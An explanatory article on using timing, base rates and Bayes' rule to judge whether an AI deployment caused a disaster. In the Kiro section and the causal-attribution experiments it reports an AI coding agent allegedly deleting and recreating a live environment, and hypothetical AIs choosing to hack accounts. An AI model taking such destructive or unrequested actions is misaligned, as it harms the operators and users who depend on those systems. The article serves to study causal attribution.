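# Timing coincidences and base rates when linking a disaster to a recent AI deployment

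## What a coincidence in time can and cannot show

When a disaster strikes soon after a company releases an AI model, or soon after AI agents (systems that take actions through software tools as well as producing text) have behaved oddly, the timing is often the first reason anyone has to suspect the AI. In November 2026, people publicly asked how much such timing is worth as evidence when Microsoft's office services failed worldwide and, a day later, US authorities halted flights across the country, though officials found no evidence that AI caused either event, according to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026).

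### The post hoc fallacy

*Post hoc ergo propter hoc*, Latin for "after this, therefore because of this", is the traditional name for the mistake of treating sequence as proof of cause. That mistake was easy to make about the halt to flights, which came days after the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rolled out an AI system for managing air traffic. Some people suspected a connection, which the FAA denied, according to The Blaze's *You’ll never guess what caused the biggest FAA ground stop since 9/11* (2026). One event can precede another because the first caused the second, by coincidence, or because a third thing caused both. For example, if software companies hurry out their releases before the year-end holidays, and the same holidays overload online shops, then releases will precede shop failures every year without causing any of them.

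Timing is still evidence, for two reasons. First, a cause has to come before its effect, so an agent that first gained access to a system at one o'clock cannot have caused an outage that began at noon. Second, some causes act fast. A faulty program that brings down a hospital's network may well do so within hours of being installed, whereas a failure with another cause could come on any day of the year. A failure is therefore more likely to fall within those first hours if the program caused it than if something else did.

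A cause that acts slowly does not produce a close coincidence in time. In its preliminary findings, Microsoft attributed its November outage partly to a software defect that dated from July and went unnoticed until traffic conditions exposed it, IBTimes UK reported. Anyone who looked for a cause only in the week before the outage would have missed the defect.

### How people judge causes from timing

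People infer causes from the order of events even when better information contradicts it. *The order of things* (2014) summarises 2006 work by the psychologists David Lagnado and Steven Sloman, in which people drew causal conclusions from order alone when they knew nothing of the mechanism. They also did so when order conflicted with which events tended to occur together over many trials, and with what happened when someone deliberately set one event off.

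People's beliefs about causes also influence the order in which they perceive events. In *Time Reordered*, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado showed participants a short animation of three objects in which one object began to move before the one that had supposedly set it moving. Participants reported the order that made causal sense. When asked to pick out the clip they had watched, they preferred a different one, in which the presumed cause came first. Disaster investigators therefore have reason to build the timeline from machine records, and to be wary of a witness who remembers that the AI malfunctioned just before the power went out.

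Closeness in time is a separate matter from order. Two experiments in Buehner and May (2003), *Rethinking temporal contiguity and the judgement of causality*, showed that the effect of a delay depends on how long people expect the cause to take. In earlier experiments, from 1989 onwards, people had failed to identify a causal relation once more than two seconds separated cause and effect, and psychologists had taken this to mean that delay always impairs causal learning. Buehner and May found that in the older procedure a longer delay also came with weaker evidence for the relation, so either could have misled the participants. In two experiments with a physical apparatus, Buehner and McGregor (2006), *Temporal delays can facilitate causal attribution*, found that delays helped people to learn the causal relation and that immediate effects made it harder.

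Outside the laboratory, people can link a cause to an effect that comes much more than two seconds later. The Psychonomic Society's *What could possibly have caused this?* describes a 16-day study in which participants learned the relation between taking a medication and later changes in pain, even when almost a whole day separated the two. Their predictions in the second half of the study were somewhat weaker when the delay was longer.

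When several events happen at the same moment, people may infer a hidden common cause. *Causes, Coincidences, and Theories* (Griffiths, 2004) reports an experiment in which 64 members of the MIT community watched cartoon cans of an invented explosive. They first saw cans set one another off after a short delay. Then all the cans on the screen (two, three, four or six, depending on the group) exploded at once. Nobody called this a chain reaction, because they had learned that a chain takes time. Most people who saw two cans explode thought the explosions were independent, while most who saw six inferred a hidden common cause from a single observation.

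People can reason sensibly about time. In the four experiments in *Time in causal structure learning*, a statistical model that excludes any cause coming after its effect predicted participants' judgments well. But these judgments also depend on how long people expect a cause to take, and few people have well-founded expectations about how long an AI system takes to do damage. Someone who assumes that AI failures are instantaneous will find an outage ten minutes after a release very persuasive evidence that the release caused it, and may never connect the release with a failure three months later.

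### Odds and Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule expresses the intuition mathematically, and it is simplest with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

The *prior odds* are the odds that the AI caused the disaster before the timing comes into account, and the *posterior odds* are the odds afterwards. Between them stands the *likelihood ratio*: how probable the evidence is if the AI caused the disaster, divided by how probable it is if the AI did not. The rule is

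posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a payment network fails within a day of a new AI agent being connected to it. Based only on the kind of failure, an analyst puts the probability that the agent caused it at 2%, or odds of 1 to 49. The analyst expects 60% of the failures caused by such an agent to occur in its first day, and 5% of failures with other causes to fall within a day of such a connection by chance. The likelihood ratio is therefore 60/5, or 12, and the posterior odds are 12 to 49, a probability of about 20%. The timing has raised the probability tenfold, but the odds are still about four to one against the agent being the cause. Someone who commits the post hoc fallacy considers the 60% but ignores the 5% and the 2%.

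### When a coincidence becomes a discovery

Even a very improbable event may not be evidence of anything. On 11 September 2002, a year after the attacks on New York, the state lottery's three-digit draw came up 9-1-1. The chance of that was 1 in 1,000, but Griffiths points out that 7-2-3 would have been just as improbable and nobody would have remarked on it. Unlike 7-2-3, 9-1-1 suggests another explanation, under which the result would have been more likely.

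*From mere coincidences to meaningful discoveries* (Griffiths and Tenenbaum, 2007) defines a coincidence as an event that supports an alternative to one's current theory, but not necessarily by enough to make one accept the alternative, given how improbable it was to begin with. In terms of Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio for the alternative is high and its prior odds are low. If either rises far enough, the event counts as evidence rather than a coincidence.

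Their example of a coincidence that led to a discovery is the London cholera outbreak of 1854, which killed more than 500 people in a fortnight. The physician John Snow suspected a water pump on Broad Street but found little contamination in it. He then collected the victims' locations and found that they clustered tightly around the pump. Snow had already begun to argue against the common belief that bad air spread cholera, so he found a contaminated pump a more plausible cause than most of his contemporaries did, and the same cluster would have convinced them less.

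Griffiths tested how prior plausibility affects judgments of coincidence in 101 Stanford undergraduates. Some read about people who claimed to influence coin tosses by psychic power, others about drugs meant to alter the sex of unborn rats. Both groups saw the same numbers, eight sets of 100 trials with between 47 and 99 heads or males. Some students rated how likely the psychic power or the drug effect was, and others chose between "just a coincidence" and "compelling evidence". Students who read about the drugs needed much less evidence to be convinced, and 63 male rats drew the same response as 87 heads. Griffiths used the choices to infer the students' prior probabilities, which had a median of 0.0004 for psychic power and 0.23 for the drug.

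Those two figures show how much the prior matters. For eight heads in eight tosses, Griffiths' formula gives a likelihood ratio of about 28 in favour of some influence on the coin (it assumes that an influence could give the coin any bias with equal probability). Multiplying that ratio by the prior odds gives an 89% probability that the drug has an effect after eight males in a row, but only about a 1% probability that the psychic influences the coin after eight heads. After sixteen heads, the likelihood ratio is nearly 3,900 and the probability for the psychic rises to about 60%. Griffiths uses the term *suspicious coincidences* for results with posterior odds near even, which are too strong to dismiss but too weak to accept, and so call for further investigation.

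A later study by Qiong Cao and Lisa Feigenson found a similar turning point. PsyPost's *Adults and children judge coincidences differently, study reveals* reports that, when no explanation was offered, adults rated a set of events as more coincidental as more of them occurred together, but less coincidental when all of them did. At that point, the adults seem to have concluded that something other than chance was responsible.

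Griffiths and Tenenbaum argue that people judge the strength of a coincidence accurately but are often misled because they overestimate the prior, meaning how plausible the novel cause was in the first place. With disasters, people can probably get the likelihood ratio wrong too. The students knew that a fair coin lands heads half the time, but nobody gives the public the corresponding figure for cloud outages or train crashes. The right prior for an AI explanation also varies enormously from case to case. It is much higher when an agent had permission to change settings on the system that failed, which resembles the rat drug, than when someone blames a new chatbot for an earthquake, which resembles the psychic.

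### The law of truly large numbers

In 1989 the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Frederick Mosteller described the *law of truly large numbers*, which is that "with a large enough sample, any outrageous thing is likely to happen". In the standard illustration, given in MathWorld's *Law of Truly Large Numbers*, an event is surprising if its chance is one in a million, and the United States alone should then expect close to 100,000 surprising events a year. The figure follows if each of some 250 million people has one such chance a day, which makes 250 events a day and about 91,000 a year.

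The number of possible matches grows faster than most people expect. In the birthday problem, 23 people are enough for an even chance that two of them share a birthday, because they form 253 pairs. Similarly, ten releases and ten disasters in a season make a hundred pairs, and any pair that falls close together in time can become a story.

The categories are also loose. On the Friday when flights stopped, a cruise ship overturned in New Orleans after a tanker hit it, drones appeared over an American air base in Britain, and someone found a bomb near an ethanol plant in Ohio. CityNews' *Could everything be broken?* (2026) listed all three among the things that made the week feel strange. An observer who would have been equally struck by any of these events, on the same day or a few days either side, has to count all those possibilities before calling the actual coincidence improbable. For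 the same reason, a single release coincidence is limited evidence, because its likelihood ratio cannot exceed one divided by the chance that a release would have fallen that close to the disaster anyway.

However, the law does not show that any particular coincidence is due to chance. Snow's cluster was one of countless clusters that people could have noticed in Victorian London, and it pointed to the cause. Judging whether chance adequately explains a given coincidence requires knowing how many such coincidences to expect by chance.

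### Events at a constant rate

That number depends on the *background rate*, which is how often disasters of the same kind occur when the suspected AI is not involved. The simplest way to turn a rate into a probability is the Poisson model, which assumes that events occur independently at a constant average rate.

Cut a stretch of time T into n short slices. Each slice has a probability of about rate × T/n of containing an event, so the probability that all of them are empty is (1 − rate × T/n) multiplied by itself n times. As the slices get shorter, this product approaches exp(−rate × T), where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The probability of at least one event is whatever remains:

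P(at least one in time T) = 1 − exp(−rate × T)

The rate and T must use the same unit of time. Suppose serious cloud outages occur six times a year. For the seven days after a model release, rate × T is 6 × 7/365, or 0.115, and the probability of at least one outage is 1 − exp(−0.115), about 11%. So about one release in nine would be followed by a serious outage within a week even if releases never caused outages. Over thirty days the probability is 39%.

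The model also gives the probability of exactly k events, (rate × T)^k × exp(−rate × T)/k!, where k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (and 0! is 1). This formula can show whether an apparent cluster needs explaining, in space as well as in time. Late in the Second World War, many Londoners believed that German flying bombs were landing in clusters and hitting poorer districts disproportionately. R. D. Clarke, of the Prudential Assurance Company, divided 144 square miles of south London, where 537 bombs had fallen, into small squares and counted the bombs in each. According to Griffiths and Tenenbaum, the counts fitted the Poisson model, and Clarke concluded that they did not support the clustering hypothesis.

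Chance alone produces clusters, which makes the Londoners' mistake easy to understand. With an average of 3.7 bombs per square mile, the model predicts that three or four of the 144 square miles will get no bombs and about five will get eight or more. People living in those five would have found it hard to believe that nobody was aiming at them. Chance events also cluster in time, so a fortnight with three disasters may need no explanation beyond the background rate. This reasoning assumes a constant rate, which is often a poor assumption because storms have seasons and one failure can set off another.

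### The order of work

The analyst first writes down what "the AI caused it" would mean in this case and how probable that was before considering the timing. The analyst then sets the *exposure date*, the moment from which this AI could have produced the harm, and the *window*, the range of delays that will count as close. Both are based on what is known of the mechanism and are not adjusted to fit the disaster. Next, the analyst estimates the background rate of such disasters and the *coverage*, the share of all days that fall within the window after some comparable AI event. The analyst uses these and the *lag*, the delay that actually occurred, to calculate a likelihood ratio. If there are several releases and several disasters, the analyst tests the whole series together. The analyst then adds other signals, taking care not to count the same information twice, and the agents' own logs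 where they exist, because a match to the second between actions and failures can outweigh all the evidence from dates. The analyst also considers whether somebody could have chosen the timing to throw suspicion on the AI or to hide their own role. Finally, the analyst converts the posterior odds into a probability and uses it to decide what to say and do.

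## Stating what "the AI caused it" means before checking dates

"The AI caused it" can mean several things, which imply different delays between the AI event and the disaster. An agent that deletes a database does its damage within seconds, while faulty AI-written code may run harmlessly for months. Because some version of the claim will fit almost any delay, the analyst should write down the versions, and the delay each implies, before checking the dates.

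Six hypotheses cover most cases. An AI agent may have taken a harmful step that nobody asked for. A person may have deliberately used AI to do harm, for instance to write an attack program. An AI component of a larger system, such as a model that forecasts demand on a power grid, may have malfunctioned. AI-written code, or a change that an AI tool made to a system, may have failed. People's reaction to AI may have caused the failure, as when engineers rush out patches because a new model is good at finding security holes. This is a possibility to consider for the American outages of November 2026. Finally, AI may have had no part.

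| Hypothesis | Predicted lag | Record that would tell it apart |
|---|---|---|
| An agent acted on its own | Seconds to minutes after the agent's action | Agent's action log, showing the harmful step and no instruction to take it |
| A person used AI to do harm | Days to months after the person gained access to the AI, depending on preparation | The person's exchanges with the AI, and traces of the attack |
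| An AI component malfunctioned | Seconds to hours after the component started work or met an unusual input | The component's inputs and outputs, and a rerun that reproduces the error |
| AI-written code or an AI-made change failed | Minutes if the fault acts at once, weeks or months if it needs a trigger | Version history, showing who or what wrote the faulty part |
| People's reaction to AI caused the failure | Days to weeks after the news that prompted the reaction | Work orders and messages that give the reason for the change |
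| AI had no part | No pattern | A complete explanation without AI, or the same failure where no AI was running |

These lags are based on how each mechanism works, not on counts of past cases. They also rest on the assumption that nobody arranged the timing or altered the records. The slow version of the fourth hypothesis is easy to overlook because an AI-written defect could stay hidden as long as the one behind Microsoft's November outage did.

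Treating the hypotheses as one claim also distorts the arithmetic. Suppose a hospital gives a coding agent access to its network, and the network fails within three days. Before considering the timing, an analyst gives a 1% probability to the agent having acted on its own, 3% to a failed AI-made change, 2% to a hurried reaction and 94% to no AI involvement. The analyst expects 50%, 20%, 10% and 5% of these kinds of failure, respectively, to fall within those three days. Multiplying each probability by its matching percentage gives 0.5, 0.6, 0.2 and 4.7, which add up to 6.0. The three AI hypotheses make up 1.3 of that total, so the probability of some AI cause is about 22%, and a failed change is slightly more probable than an agent acting on its own. If the analyst had applied the agent's likelihood ratio of 10 (50/5) to the entire 6% prior probability of AI involvement, the answer would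 have been 39%.

### Involvement and necessity

Each hypothesis also needs to distinguish "AI was involved," which means only that an AI system appears somewhere in the events, from the stronger claim that the harm would not have happened without the AI. Lawyers call the test for the stronger claim the *but-for test*. An AI system can be involved only because the event disrupted it. Microsoft's November outage, for example, also disrupted its AI assistant, Copilot, and IBTimes UK pointed out that an infrastructure failure can affect an AI product without AI being responsible for it.

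The but-for test requires deciding what would have happened without the agent. A person might have done the same job, or nobody might have done it. A harm can also have several necessary causes. If a company gives an agent too much access and the agent then deletes something important, the harm required both, so "the permissions were wrong" and "the agent caused it" can both be true. The test fails when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. If an agent wipes a server in the same minute that a fire destroys it, the data would have been lost without the agent or without the fire, so neither passes the test.

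### The Kiro dispute

A dispute over AWS Cost Explorer, which customers of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), use to track their spending, depended on this distinction. On 20 February 2026 the Financial Times reported that the tool had gone down for 13 hours the previous December, after engineers let Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro, make changes. According to The Standard's account of that report, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The Financial Times relied on four unnamed people, and AWS never published its internal report on the cause, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims* quotes a senior AWS employee who described at least two outages in which engineers had let the AI resolve a problem without intervening, and called them "small but entirely foreseeable".

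Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, that no customer had asked about it, and that the same problem could occur with any developer tool or by hand. It called the claim of a second event "entirely false". CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* reports that Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said that Kiro requests authorisation before acting.

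Amazon's argument shows that this kind of failure can happen without an AI, but not that this one would have. As Gizmodo objected, a person could have made the same error, but no person did. Whether "coincidence" is a fair word depends on how often engineers make that error compared with agents doing the same work, and Amazon's statement gives neither rate. Suppose agents wrongly delete a live system once in 1,000 repair jobs and engineers once in 5,000. If the agents' deletions include all those that engineers would have made anyway, four in five would not have happened without an agent. If the two rates were equal, "coincidence" would be accurate.

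The access controls may also have been a necessary cause. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which could stop mistakes by engineers as well as by AI agents. The most defensible reading of the public evidence is that Kiro's action and the excessive permissions were both necessary, although the claim about Kiro depends on anonymous sources whose account Amazon disputes.

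Timing cannot settle the dispute. Gizmodo reported that Amazon had introduced Kiro in July, about five months before the outage, so the release date does not help. Logs matched to the second might show that the service failed just after Kiro's change, but this would fit both accounts, since a badly configured role would have let the agent do the damage just as quickly. Records of what the engineers asked for, what the agent proposed and who approved it could settle the dispute.

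A similar argument followed in March 2026, when Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week. One of them shut shoppers out of checkout for six hours, according to Fortune (2026). A later Fortune article (2026) reported that internal documents first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting about them. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that the cause of that incident was unrelated to AI. Whoever deleted the reference may have been correcting an error or concealing AI's role, so an investigator would want the earlier drafts as well as the final version.

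### How people divide causation between humans and AI

Witnesses and journalists use more than the but-for test to judge causes. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments with British and American participants. Everyone read an invented story in which a user and an AI system contributed to the hacking of bank accounts. They rated, from 0 to 100, how far the user and the AI had each caused the loss, how much blame each deserved, how well each could have foreseen the loss, and how likely the loss would have been without each.

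In the first experiment, 50 people read that a user had told the AI to make money and that the AI chose to do so by hacking. On average, they rated the AI's causation at 80 and the user's at 42. They also thought the loss would have been less likely without the AI than without the user, so here their causal ratings matched the but-for test.

The second experiment, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided for itself. When the user ordered the hacking, participants rated the user's causal role at 82 and the AI's at 62, even though they thought the loss would have been about as likely without the user as without the AI. Their ratings therefore reflected more than whether each was necessary for the loss. When the AI chose the method, participants rated the AI higher, at 80 compared with 51 for the user. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made no significant difference.

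The third experiment reversed the roles. When an AI told a person to make money and the person chose to hack, the person scored above 90 for causation and the AI below 30, a much wider gap than when the AI had made the same choice. The fourth experiment added a developer who had skipped security tests or ignored their results. Participants then rated the user as less of a cause, but their ratings of the AI hardly changed. The fifth split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the AI had chosen the method, this split lowered the user's score from 51 to 25, even though the user had done the same thing and the scores did not have to add up to a fixed total.

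The experiments suggest that the two accounts of the Kiro outage would leave readers with different impressions, even if they agreed on every fact. The Financial Times described engineers who set a task and an agent that chose a destructive method. In stories of that kind, participants saw the AI as the main cause. Amazon's account of a badly configured role draws attention to people. Carro and Lagnado told their participants plainly who had done what, so the effect of wording may be larger in a real outage, where the public has to guess.

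Legal findings of fault are not a reliable guide to causation either. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, trained 199 Americans in simplified legal tests, including the but-for test, and had each act as a juror in two cases. Of the 190 whose answers passed the checks in both cases, 69 assigned some fault to the AI itself. In a case about lost business data, one juror gave the AI 65% of the fault because it had deleted the data without checking with anyone. Another gave it 35% because it could delete files only with the deploying company's permission. This reasoning is similar to Amazon's argument about access controls.

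The researchers then told the jurors that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault. In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, the deploying company did not take over the AI's whole share, and some of it went to the user or the victim. Much of this shift happened because jurors raised everyone else's share in proportion, but in 26 of 95 judgments the user or the victim received more than that would explain. A verdict that divides fault among people and companies can therefore hide a large part played by an AI and make someone else's part look larger than the jurors first thought.

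### What incident databases count

An analyst estimating how often AI causes a given kind of failure will probably consult a public database of AI incidents. These databases often count cases in which nobody has shown that the harm depended on the AI. For example, a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) lists a ChatGPT outage on 19 July 2026 as an AI incident. Users had reported slow responses and the error codes that web servers send when a machine behind them is failing or overloaded. The AI-written explanation in the OECD's *Global ChatGPT Outage Disrupts Service Worldwide* (2026) is that the AI system's malfunction disrupted critical infrastructure. The entry does not identify what went wrong, and an ordinary server fault would fit the symptoms. An analyst who counted it as a case of AI bringing down infrastructure would be counting an outage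 of the AI service itself.

The monitor's method makes such entries likely. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. Software gathers news stories that mention AI-related concepts, language models classify them, and each event gets the most common label among its articles. The OECD does not independently verify the information. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and later ones are likely to appear as a separate event, so an engineering report published two weeks after an outage may never correct the first entry. The monitor also misses any failure that no journalist connects with AI.

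The AI Incident Database, a volunteer-supported archive, requires only that an AI system be "implicated" in an alleged harm or near harm. Atherton and McGregor (2026) explain in the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* that it records public allegations and does not rule on every factual claim. Its entry on Kiro, *Incident 1442* (AI Incident Database, 2026), describes the agent's part as reported and alleged, and includes Amazon's denial. However, software gave the same entry a label listing AI as the main cause, so a researcher who downloads only the labels will miss the dispute. The entry's date, 15 December 2025, is a guess because the press reports said only "mid-December", so it can't be used to measure a lag of a few days.

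The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) also notes Amazon's denial but concludes that the AI system's malfunction directly caused the harm. A third collection, the AIAAIC Repository, includes events that only "potentially" cause harm, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026).

Some researchers apply stricter rules. The CSET AI Harm Taxonomy requires four elements, including a direct link to the AI's behaviour, as *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) explains. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) pools records from all three databases and keeps only those in which harm occurred and an AI system's development, use or malfunction contributed to it. The study excludes generic IT failures, so the ChatGPT outage would be excluded if an ordinary server fault caused it, while the Kiro outage would probably stay. Even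 this rule is looser than the but-for test, because something can contribute to a harm without being necessary to it.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) defends databases that overcount some incidents, arguing that people report so few AI harms that even an inflated count is probably a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. That may hold for the total, but it does not help an analyst determine which hypothesis is true of a single outage. The databases rarely record the information needed to do so. A comparison in *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) found that the OECD monitor, AIAAIC and MIT's incident tracker have no explicit field for how an agent produced the harm, and that the AI Incident Database covers this only partly, through optional labels. One proposed improvement, which *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident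 response* (2026) traces to work from 2024, is to record how certain each causal claim is. Until databases do this routinely, an analyst has to reread the reports behind each entry and assign it to one of the six hypotheses, or mark the cause as unknown.

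## Estimating how often such disasters happen anyway

Once the hypotheses are written down, the analyst needs the background rate. Suppose an explosion at a fuel depot kills 14 people nine days after a company releases a new model. If the world has 12 such explosions a year, the expected number in a 14-day window (rate × T) is 12 × 14/365, or 0.46. The Poisson formula gives 1 − exp(−0.46), so the chance of at least one explosion in the 14 days after any given release is about 37%.

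The formula is easy, and most of the work goes into finding the figure of 12. The analyst defines a class of disaster, chooses a data source, counts the events, adjusts the count for trends and changes in reporting, and states how uncertain the result is. The definition comes first because someone who has already seen the data can choose a definition that gives the answer they want.

### Defining the class

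The definition of which disasters to count should not use details learned from the disaster being investigated. Suppose an explosion at a fuel depot killed 14 people. "Explosions at industrial sites that kill at least ten people" is a suitable definition because someone could have written it before the depot blew up. "Explosions at fuel depots that kill 14 people" is unsuitable because it takes the type of site and the exact death toll from this explosion, and nobody would have chosen that combination beforehand.

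Each detail added to the definition shrinks the class of events, until any event looks unique. The halt to American flights in November 2026, for example, fell on a Friday. Suppose a national ground stop, an order that keeps aircraft from taking off anywhere in the country, happens once every five years. The chance of one in the 14 days after a given release is then 0.8%. For "a national ground stop on a Friday" the chance is only 0.1%, which makes the coincidence look seven times as striking. But a ground stop on a Tuesday would have raised the same suspicions. A ground stop caused by an AI would also fall on a Friday only about one time in seven, so the detail reduces both probabilities in the likelihood ratio by the same factor and cancels out. A detail belongs in the definition only if it would be more or less likely had an AI caused the event.

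A class can also be too broad. If it includes every kind of bad news, something in it will follow every release, and timing can't count as evidence. There is rarely one correct class, so the analyst should report two or three nested ones. For the ground stop, these might be national ground stops and all sudden national failures of transport, payments or communications. If there are four such failures a year, the chance of one within 14 days is 14%, compared with 0.8% for ground stops alone. If the two classes lead to different conclusions, the analyst should tell readers that the answer depends on the definition. The analyst should also leave the disaster under investigation out of the count, because it prompted the analysis.

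### Data sources and their gaps

The broadest source is the Emergency Events Database, EM-DAT, which the University of Louvain in Belgium has maintained since 1988. An event qualifies if it kills at least ten people, affects at least 100, or leads to a declared emergency or a call for international help. EM-DAT's *Earth, Wind & Fire* (2026) counts 358 disasters from natural hazards in 2025, compared with an average of 377 a year from 2005 to 2024. These counts include droughts, which an analyst of sudden disasters should remove.

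That report leaves out accidents involving technology, which are usually more relevant to AI. *Technological Disasters* (2022), from CRED, the research centre that runs EM-DAT, counts 5,390 such accidents from 2000 to 2021, or 245 a year. Transport accidents make up 69%, which leaves about 76 industrial and miscellaneous accidents a year.

Delforge, Wathelet and colleagues acknowledge in *EM-DAT* that the database omits some disasters and lacks figures for others. EM-DAT's *Specific Biases* reports that coverage is worse in sub-Saharan Africa and that events that barely meet the entry criteria are more likely to be missing. A cloud outage that injures nobody would probably not qualify. For such outages, an analyst might use Downdetector, which counts users' complaints.

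*Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* counts 646 documented blackouts in North America from 1984 to 2002, or 34 a year. That rate is too old to apply to 2026, but the Department of Energy's *Electric Disturbance Events (OE-417) Annual Summaries*, which go back to 2000, allow a newer count for the United States. Some of those records are incomplete. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) had to discard every report in which the number of customers affected was unknown or not a plain number, so a rate based only on failures above a certain size will be too low. The American records also exclude failures abroad, such as the one on 26 September 2025 that cut off more than two million customers in Mexico. Maintenance work on high-voltage lines triggered it, according to the International Energy Agency.

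The US Chemical Safety Board received reports of over 500 serious chemical incidents in the first five years of its reporting rule, according to its *US Chemical Safety Board Releases Volume 3 of Chemical Incident Reports*. That count excludes incidents that companies failed to report. Fabre and Watson (2025), in *Linking the Unplanned Explosions at Munitions Sites Database to the Global Framework*, count 674 accidental explosions at ammunition depots and similar sites worldwide from 1979 to 2024, nearly 15 a year. Their data come mainly from news reports and government websites, so secretive countries are probably under-represented. The cause is undetermined or unrecorded in 28.9% of cases. It is therefore not unusual for a disaster to have no public explanation after several weeks, and the lack of an explanation is weak evidence that AI was involved.

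The table converts these rates into the chance of at least one event in the 14 days after a release, assuming a constant rate and independent events.

| Class | Source | Period | Events a year | Chance within 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural-hazard disasters, worldwide | EM-DAT | 2025 | 358 | Nearly 100% |
| Those that killed at least 238 people | EM-DAT | 2025 | 10 | 32% |
| Those that killed more than 1,000 people | EM-DAT | 2025 | 5 | 17% |
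| Industrial and miscellaneous accidents, worldwide | CRED | 2000–2021 | 76 | 95% |
| Serious chemical incidents, United States | CSB | First five years of the rule | 100 | 98% |
| Blackouts, North America | *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* | 1984–2002 | 34 | 73% |
| Explosions at munitions sites, worldwide | Fabre and Watson | 1979–2024 | 15 | 43% |

The top three rows are nested classes. Some natural disaster will follow almost every release within two weeks, and one that kills more than 1,000 people will follow about one release in six within the same period.

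### Trends and better reporting

A count can rise because disasters become more common or because people record more of them. The number of disasters in EM-DAT climbs steeply from the 1960s, when the US government opened an office for foreign disasters. Communications also improved greatly in the following decades. EM-DAT therefore strongly recommends excluding pre-2000 data from trend analyses.

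In the munitions data, the choice of period matters more than any refinement of the formula. *Unplanned Explosions at Munitions Sites* (2012) reports 70 explosions in the ten years from 1987 to 1996, but more than 70 in the latest two years. Some of the increase may be real. However, the Small Arms Survey, the research centre that compiles the database, only began it in 2009, so it had to reconstruct the earlier years and probably missed more explosions in them. At the 1987 to 1996 rate of seven explosions a year, the chance of one within 14 days of a release is 24%. At 35 a year, it is 74%.

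Comparing serious events with milder ones can help check for better reporting, since serious events are harder to overlook. Bloomberg Law's *Rise in Chemical Accidents Should Augment Safety Board Response* notes that reportable chemical incidents in the United States rose by 51% in fiscal 2023, while those with serious injuries rose by only 11%. Better reporting would produce that pattern, but so would a real increase in minor accidents. The count has probably grown since then. Coyle (2025), in *CSB Updates Accidental Release Reporting Data*, found 58 new incidents between two updates at most five months apart, a pace well above 100 a year.

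Some trends are probably real. According to CRED, the annual number of technological disasters fell by about 12 each year between 2000 and 2021, though it cautions that the 2020 figure may reflect the pandemic or gaps in reporting. A straight line with that slope gives about 119 disasters in 2021, less than half the average for the whole period. The same line reaches zero in about 2031, so it can't be used to estimate years far beyond the data. It is simpler to count only the last five or ten years, leaving out the latest few months if reports are still coming in.

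### Why disasters bunch

*Overdispersion* means that events bunch together more than the Poisson model predicts. Causes include seasons, chain reactions, and shared software defects, which can bring down several companies at once. The way a database counts events can add to the bunching. Four of the ten deadliest entries in EM-DAT for 2025 date from November, but two of them are for the same cyclone, Senyar, because the database makes a separate entry for each country.

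To check for overdispersion, the analyst divides the record into equal periods, counts the events in each, and compares the variance of the counts with their mean. (The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, usually calculated by dividing the sum of the squared distances by one less than the number of periods.) In a Poisson process the two are equal, apart from chance variation. Suppose the monthly counts over a year are 0, 0, 1, 0, 4, 1, 0, 0, 3, 0, 2 and 1. The mean is 1 and the variance is 1.8. Even independent events would give a ratio that high about one time in 20, so one year of data is only weak evidence of bunching. With five years of monthly counts, a ratio of 1.3 would be about as unusual. A trend also raises the ratio, so the analyst should remove any trend first.

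The gaps between events are another check on the Poisson model. Under the model, gaps quickly become rarer as they get longer. *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* found that long gaps between North American blackouts were more common than the model predicts.

Bunching can make the Poisson estimate too high or too low. Suppose the 12 explosions a year come in six pairs, with the explosions in each pair only hours apart. The chance of at least one explosion in the 14 days after a release falls from 37% to 21%, because more 14-day periods have no explosions. But the chance of two or more rises from 8% to about 21%. An analyst who ignores the bunching will be too quick to dismiss a single explosion as chance, and will treat two as stronger evidence of a link than they are.

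Seasons have a similar effect. If half of the 12 events fall in one quarter of the year, the chance of at least one event within 14 days is about 60% in that quarter and 26% in the others. An analyst can count each cluster as one event and use the rate for the right season. With a long enough record, the analyst can instead avoid the Poisson model by picking many 14-day periods at random from the same season and calculating the share that contain a disaster.

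### Heavy tails

The sizes of disasters cause a separate problem, because a few disasters are hundreds of times larger than a typical one. A distribution of this kind has a *heavy tail*. For large North American blackouts, *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* found that the number above a given size is roughly inversely proportional to that size. If ten blackouts a year exceed some size, about five exceed twice that size and about one exceeds ten times it. *Analysis of major failures in Europe's power grid* (2009) lists studies that also found heavy tails in Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and China. One explanation is that cities vary enormously in size. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* measured almost the same tail for American cities as for American blackouts, and argues that the variation in city sizes causes the heavy tail in blackout sizes.

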